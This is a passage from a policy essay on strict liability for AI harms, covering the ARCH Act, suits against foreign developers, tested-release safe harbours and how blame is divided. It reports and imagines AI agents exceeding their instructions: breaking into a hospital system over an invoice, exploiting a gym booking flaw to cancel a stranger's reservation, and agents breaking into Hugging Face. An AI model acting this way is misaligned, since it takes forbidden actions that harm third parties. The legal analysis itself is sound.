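The 2023 paper proposed strict liability for general-purpose systems above 10^23 operations, which would have covered Llama 2, Falcon and many other open models. The ARCH Act's threshold is a thousand times higher, so the institute can now argue that its bill would not cover most open models.

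### Suing a Chinese developer

Suppose somebody uses Kimi K3.1 Pro to shut down an American power grid, and a state has passed a version of the ARCH Act that covers the model's developer, Moonshot. The victims would first need an American court with power over the company. The bill applies if anyone accessed the model from within the state, but a state can't override the constitutional limits on its courts. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts couldn't hear a suit against a British manufacturer whose machine had injured a worker there, because the company had not directed its business at the state. A developer that only posts weights online would make a similar argument, which would be harder to make for one that sells subscriptions to Americans.

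If the victims won, they would still have to collect. China has no treaty with the United States on enforcing judgments. Its courts have recognised a few American judgments since 2017, but they can refuse to enforce punitive damages and anything they consider contrary to the public interest. Getting them to enforce a judgment for billions against a leading AI company would be much harder than in those earlier cases.

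American courts have more influence over a company that wants American customers. After homeowners sued the Chinese firm Taishan Gypsum over drywall that gave off corrosive gas, it stopped taking part in the proceedings. In 2014 a federal judge held it in contempt and barred it and its affiliates from doing business in the United States until it rejoined the case. It did so, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $248 million. The threat of a similar ban might work on a developer with a large American business, but it would have little effect on one that gives its weights away and earns its money in China.

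Courts can easily reach the American businesses that use Chinese models. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* would make whoever deploys a model liable, so a company couldn't avoid liability by choosing an open model. The ARCH Act exempts deployers. If DoorDash's copy of a Chinese model caused a catastrophe, the victims might have a strict liability claim against the Chinese developer, which they couldn't reach, and only a negligence claim against DoorDash.

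### A safe harbour for tested releases

Several proposals would make the legal treatment of open models depend on how dangerous the models are. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tiered release, in which a developer must demonstrate safety before publishing more. It found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, would hold open models to the same rules as closed ones, with a narrow safe harbour for genuine non-commercial research.

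A broader safe harbour could protect commercial releases too. Independent testers would remove a model's refusals, train it to be as dangerous as they could, and compare it with models that people could already download. If it added little danger, the developer would escape strict liability but would still be liable for negligence. OpenAI ran a similar test before releasing gpt-oss. Its staff trained the model to be dangerous in biology and hacking, and concluded that it wasn't much more dangerous than existing open models.

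In the invented example, the American model that adds $50 million of harm would pass this test, and the one that adds $900 million would fail. The developer of the failing model could still give it to security teams first and publish the weights after they had repaired the flaws it found, which Ramakrishnan calls staged release. By then the model might be much less useful to attackers, and a second test could confirm this.

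The testers would sometimes be wrong, especially about techniques that nobody had invented yet. Victims would then bear losses that strict liability would have placed on the developer, unless developers paid into a compensation fund for each protected release. Small increases in danger could also add up to a large one over a series of releases, so the testers would need to compare new models with a fixed baseline as well as with the latest free model.

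Chinese developers that don't fear American courts would have little reason to submit their models for testing. But their American customers might insist on it if the law made deployers strictly liable for harm from untested weights. Moonshot and Z.ai would then have to pass the test to keep those customers, but whether a model had passed would not matter to a criminal who downloaded its weights.

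## Who pays when several companies and a user are involved

The Hugging Face break-in was legally simple because OpenAI had built the agents and was running them itself. Axios notes that once customers are involved, the model's maker may share responsibility with the cloud provider, the business that deployed the agent and the user. Under strict liability, a court wouldn't have to decide whether any of them was careless, but it would still have to decide which of them caused the damage and how to divide the compensation between them.

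### What the victim still has to prove

Under negligence, a hospital has to show that the developer's carelessness caused its loss, not just that the developer's model did. Weil expects many claims to fail on this point, because nobody can trace the effects of, say, a skipped safety test through a model's inner workings. Under strict liability, the hospital would only have to show that the model caused the loss.

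Ramakrishnan replies that courts already relax the requirement. If a manufacturer failed to warn of a danger, for instance, judges often let the jury presume that the customer would have heeded a warning. In a 1998 drug overdose case, a federal appeals court went further. It held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it.

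Judges are most generous in this way when they have seen strong evidence of carelessness. Under strict liability they might see no such evidence, and Ramakrishnan speculates that they would then dismiss more cases for weak proof of causation. That could hurt the family of a teenager who was already ill before he used a chatbot, but it wouldn't affect a hospital that has logs of the agent breaking in.

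### One unpaid invoice

A self-employed wheelchair seller uses an AI agent to chase unpaid bills. A small software company built the agent on a frontier developer's model and runs it on a cloud host's machines. The agent breaks into a hospital's accounts system over an unpaid invoice and corrupts its records, which costs the hospital $10 million. The developer and the host could pay the full amount. The software company has $2 million and the wheelchair seller has $100,000.

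Who should pay depends on what happened before the break-in:

- **The agent exceeded its instructions.** The seller only asked it to get the invoice paid by Friday.
- **The user intended the crime.** He told the agent to break in, and pretended that the hospital had hired him to test its security.
- **The business removed a safeguard.** The developer's software made agents ask a person before using a login that nobody had given them. The software company switched this off because its customers found it annoying.

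Under joint and several liability, the hospital can collect the whole $10 million from any responsible party, which must then recover what it can from the others. If liability is divided by fault, each party pays only its own percentage. Dividing by fault is awkward when a strictly liable developer did nothing wrong, so courts often ask juries to divide "responsibility" instead.

| What happened | Jury's division of responsibility | Developer's final cost, joint and several | Developer's cost, shares only | Hospital's unpaid loss, shares only |
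|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent exceeded instructions | Developer 60%, business 30%, user 10% | $7.9 million | $6 million | $1.9 million |
| User intended the crime | Developer 10%, business 10%, user 80% | $8.9 million | $1 million | $7.9 million |
| Business removed a safeguard | Developer 20%, business 80% | $8 million | $2 million | $6 million |

*The percentages are invented. The developer pays the hospital first and recovers the others' shares as far as their money goes.*

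Joint and several liability costs the developer about $8 million or more in every row, even when the jury finds it only a tenth responsible, because the other defendants can't pay. If each defendant pays only its own share, the developer pays less, but the hospital is left with most of the loss whenever the main culprit has little money. Most American states have restricted joint and several liability because it can make a defendant pay far more than its share, though many keep it for certain losses or for defendants with a large share of the blame.

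Under a negligence rule, if the developer had been careful, the hospital could collect at most $2.1 million from the software company and the seller, whichever rule on shares applied.

The host pays nothing in the table because it only rented out machines. It might owe something if it had ignored warnings about the agent. Porcaro suggests a much harsher rule for hosts, making the hosting provider and the model's user jointly and severally liable. That would give the hospital a rich defendant, but a host that only sees encrypted traffic can do little to prevent the break-in.

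### When a crime breaks the chain

The developer's 10 per cent share in the criminal case assumes that the developer is liable at all. If a court held that the seller's crime broke the chain of proximate cause for both companies, the hospital could collect only the seller's $100,000.

In negligence law, a user's crime usually doesn't break the chain of causation from the developer to the harm if the crime was foreseeable, but it may if the model contributed only something ordinary. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet. He doubts any court would make the developer pay for the theft, and objects that a general rule of strict liability for misuse would.

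Courts have disagreed about whether strict liability applies when a third party deliberately causes the harm. In 1913 Britain's Privy Council decided an Australian appeal about a flood that began when someone blocked a washbasin and left the tap running. It refused to apply *Rylands v Fletcher* to the building's owner because a stranger had caused the flood maliciously. Alaska's highest court ruled the other way in 1978, after thieves blew up an explosives store near Anchorage to hide a burglary. The company storing the explosives had to pay for damage to the surrounding houses, and the court thought such a theft was foreseeable enough.

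An AI agent that carries out a hack itself looks more like explosives than like a programming tutor, because the break-in is the danger that would justify strict liability. Many cases fall in between, such as a model that points out a flaw in code and leaves the user to exploit it. Ramakrishnan thinks courts could decide these cases only by asking how risky and how justified the model's release was, as they do in negligence cases.

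One compromise comes from nuclear law. Kierans and colleagues note that nuclear operators stay liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators' own security was inadequate, and would hold AI companies responsible for misuse on similar grounds. In the wheelchair seller's case, the court would again have to examine the developer's safeguards, which would require much of the evidence that strict liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

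### The Australian gym

The fitness-class incident involved most of the same parties but caused almost no damage. The user, known only as Andrew, worked for a company that sells AI products. His assistant was OpenClaw, an open-source program running on Anthropic's Claude. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), OpenClaw first used a security flaw to book him into classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. He then asked it to move him up a waiting list.

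The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* reports that the agent then found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. The agent cancelled a stranger's reservation, which moved Andrew from fourth place to third. He told it to undo the cancellation, but it couldn't.

The Australian technology lawyer Hayden Delaney, quoted in Security Affairs' *Gym Booking Task Turns Into Real-World AI Cyberattack*, thought responsibility could fall on the user, the designer of the agent software, the model's developer or even the operator of the vulnerable system. He called this an unknown area of Australian law. A guide on Mondaq suggests people would likely sue the company that owns the software, since nobody can sue the AI. OpenClaw is free, so suing its makers might not recover much money.

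A court dividing blame could start with the advice that the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cybersecurity agency, published the day after the story broke. ASD (2026) told users to review and approve what their agents do, and told software makers to look for vulnerabilities and check who is using their services. Andrew hadn't approved the cancellation, but if he knew how the agent had got him the earlier bookings, his next request was a little reckless. The booking system's maker had left out a basic check and would probably get the largest share of the blame.

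Under strict developer liability, Anthropic would owe the stranger compensation for losing a place on a waiting list, though the place may be worth nothing. The booking company could have prevented this accident with a few lines of code, so holding Anthropic liable looks wrong here. But thousands of other websites have similar flaws, and Anthropic could protect them all at once by training Claude not to exploit them. Which company can prevent such accidents most cheaply therefore depends on whether one considers only this accident or all accidents like it.

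### Why the ARCH Act exempts everyone else

The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act would make only frontier developers in the "chain of development" strictly liable for a catastrophe. If one developer trained the base model and another made it more capable, the victims could collect full damages from either, and the two would then split the cost according to how much each had contributed. Deployers, integrators, resellers, cloud hosts and users would owe nothing under the Act unless they were part of the same business as the developer.

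If the wheelchair seller's agent had caused a statewide blackout instead of damaging one hospital's records, the developer would therefore have to pay in the two versions without a crime, including the one where the software company removed the safeguard. The developer would probably have to pay in the criminal version too, unless a court found that the crime had broken the chain of causation. The software company would be exempt despite removing the safeguard, because it has never trained a model at anything near the required scale.

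The Act would also void any contract term that makes a customer cover the developer's liability under it. The institute says that developers routinely use such terms to pass the risk to businesses with little ability to test the models. The Act would also prevent terms of service from forcing victims into arbitration or limiting their damages.

A developer might still try to recover the money from a careless customer. It could sue the software company for breaking a promise to leave the safeguard on, and claim as damages what it had paid the victims. The software company would argue that this was in effect a banned indemnity, and the bill is unclear on this point. It allows developers to seek contributions from "other responsible developers" but doesn't mention customers.

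The best reason for this arrangement is that the developer can test and fix the model for everyone, while each customer sees only a small part of the problem. Webber and Newkirk (2026) point out in *Companies may be held liable when AI harms their clients and customers* that AI errors are often hard to detect without independent verification, which a small business may be unable to afford. Most deployers also have far too little money to pay for a catastrophe.

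The objection is that an exempt deployer has less reason to be careful. If keeping the approval step costs the software company $50,000 a year and prevents $300,000 of expected catastrophic harm, society is better off with the step, but the company saves $50,000 by dropping it. Victims could still sue the company for negligence, which the exemption doesn't cover, but they would have little reason to if the developer had already paid them in full.

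Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, argues that a company that deploys an AI should be responsible for it as it would be for a human agent. He discusses a German ruling that held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. Google was both the developer and the deployer, so the court did not have to choose between the two. The Hawley–Murphy bill would make developers and operators liable for different failings.

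Kyle Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, asks what risk remains after everyone has taken care, who can reduce it and who can insure it. His approach supports making the developer pay when an agent starts hacking on its own, but much less so when a customer has disabled the developer's precautions, since the customer could have prevented the harm by leaving them in place. The ARCH Act treats both cases the same way. An exception for cases where a customer deliberately removes a safeguard would fix this, as long as the developer still had to pay whatever the customer couldn't.

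### Would developers take over their customers' businesses?

The same problem lies behind the third drawback that Kahn named, that strict liability might push AI companies into their customers' businesses.

Suppose the software company makes $5 million a year before any charge for accidents. Its agents cause $8 million of expected harm a year, or $3 million if it spends $1 million to have people approve risky actions. The developer has to pay for the harm but can't see whether anyone is approving those actions.

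The developer can raise its price, but it has to assume the worst and charge an extra $8 million, which would put the software company out of business. It can refuse such customers. Or it can offer the service itself, pay for the approvals and the remaining harm, and make a profit of $1 million. If the developer knew little about chasing invoices and would make only $3 million before those costs, nobody would offer the service, even though society would have gained from it.

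The result changes if the developer can check. It could then charge an extra $3 million to customers who keep the approval step, and the software company would stay in business with $1 million in profit. So liability alone doesn't push developers into their customers' markets. They also have to be unable to monitor those customers. (The software company's original $5 million wasn't all honestly earned either, because other people were bearing $8 million of harm.)

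Developers already restrict what their customers do. OpenAI's 2025 usage policies forbid tailored legal or medical advice without the involvement of a licensed professional, and Anthropic requires a qualified person to review its models' output in several high-risk fields. Both companies also make business customers cover some claims that arise from the customers' own use. Under the ARCH Act, developers couldn't pass on the cost of catastrophes this way, so they would probably rely more on restrictions and prices.

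Copyright is an encouraging example. In 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers who were sued over the output of its Copilot products, provided the customers had left the built-in filters on. Other AI companies made similar promises. These companies conditionally accepted responsibility for what customers did with their models, without taking over the customers' businesses. However, copyright claims are smaller and more familiar than claims over a blackout would be.

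Companies in other industries have also stopped selling to risky customers. In the 1980s, Vitek made jaw implants that contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's Teflon. The implants fell apart, Vitek went bankrupt, and hundreds of patients sued DuPont instead. DuPont won nearly every case, but the defence cost it millions of dollars a year, and in 1993 it announced that it would stop supplying makers of permanent implants. In 1998, Congress protected most suppliers of implant materials from such lawsuits. DuPont never went into the implant business itself, presumably because it knew little about surgery and the sales were tiny.

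Liability can give large companies an incentive to leave dangerous work to small ones that victims can't usefully sue. The economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in 1990 that attempts to avoid liability for long-term hazards had increased the number of small American corporations by about 20 per cent between 1967 and 1980. This tactic works only if liability falls on whoever does the work. The ARCH Act makes a developer liable for harm its model causes even when another company deploys it, so the developer would gain nothing by leaving risky uses to a small deployer.

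AI companies are already moving into their customers' markets without strict liability. Anthropic sells a coding agent that competes with tools other companies build on Claude, and OpenAI launched a health version of ChatGPT in 2026. If a strict liability law passes, it will be hard to tell how much of the trend the law caused.

Customers are partly protected because they can switch developers. Messer (2026), in *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network*, reports that the share of enterprises running three or more families of AI models has risen from 68 to 81 per cent. A hospital software company could leave a developer that started competing with it. Switching would help less if every frontier developer faced the same law and had raised its price or stopped serving hospitals.

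Developers seem most likely to refuse to supply AI for medicine and law. Schneier thinks liability could make AI doctors and lawyers commercially unviable, and Ramakrishnan expects strict liability to steer developers away from vulnerable consumers towards equally profitable business customers. An Act limited to catastrophes would affect ordinary markets much less, but operators of power grids and biology laboratories would have more reason to worry that developers would turn them away.

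### Finding out whose model did it

The hospital can't sue anyone until it knows where the agent came from. Hugging Face detected and analyzed its break-in largely with its own AI tools, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Even OpenAI and Anthropic were slow to notice what their own agents had done. A hospital with two IT staff might see only some corrupted records and a strange login.

In the invoice case, the trail would probably begin with a network address belonging to the cloud host. The host could identify the customer that had rented the machine. The software company would then have to work out which of its agents was running at the time and, if it used three families of models, which one was running the agent when it broke in. The developer might be the only company with the full exchange between the agent and the model, and some developers agree not to keep such records for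 business customers who want privacy. Any of these companies could have deleted its records by the time the hospital noticed.

A logging law would need to cover deployers, hosts and developers. It could make deployers record which model ordered each action, and make hosts and developers keep matching records for a year or two. Kierans and colleagues point to aviation, where software makers must document each stage of development so that regulators can check it. Those documents help to explain why software failed, but the hospital needs something closer to a flight recorder. The records would often contain customers' confidential data, so the law would also have to limit who could see them.

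Companies need to read their logs as well as keep them. The White House's demand for immediate disclosure covers only incidents a company knows about, so companies still have an incentive not to look. Anthropic took months to find its visa and police incidents, and a duty to search the logs regularly and notify anyone affected would probably have shortened that time.

Ramakrishnan worries that strict liability could reward developers for publishing their weights, because victims can't use the developer's logs to trace an open model. Under negligence, a jury might fault a developer for choosing the riskier kind of release without a good reason. Strict liability has no equivalent penalty if the victim can't prove whose model caused the harm.

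Courts have occasionally helped victims who couldn't identify who harmed them. In 1980 California's highest court let women harmed by DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy, sue its manufacturers, with each liable for a share of the damages based on its share of the market. The women couldn't find out who had made the pills their mothers took, but all the pills were made to the same formula. AI models, by contrast, differ a good deal in how readily they hack. If a hospital could prove only that some AI agent had broken into its systems, dividing the damages by market share would make the most careful developer pay for harm done by its competitors' agents, and that developer would pay the most if it had the most customers.
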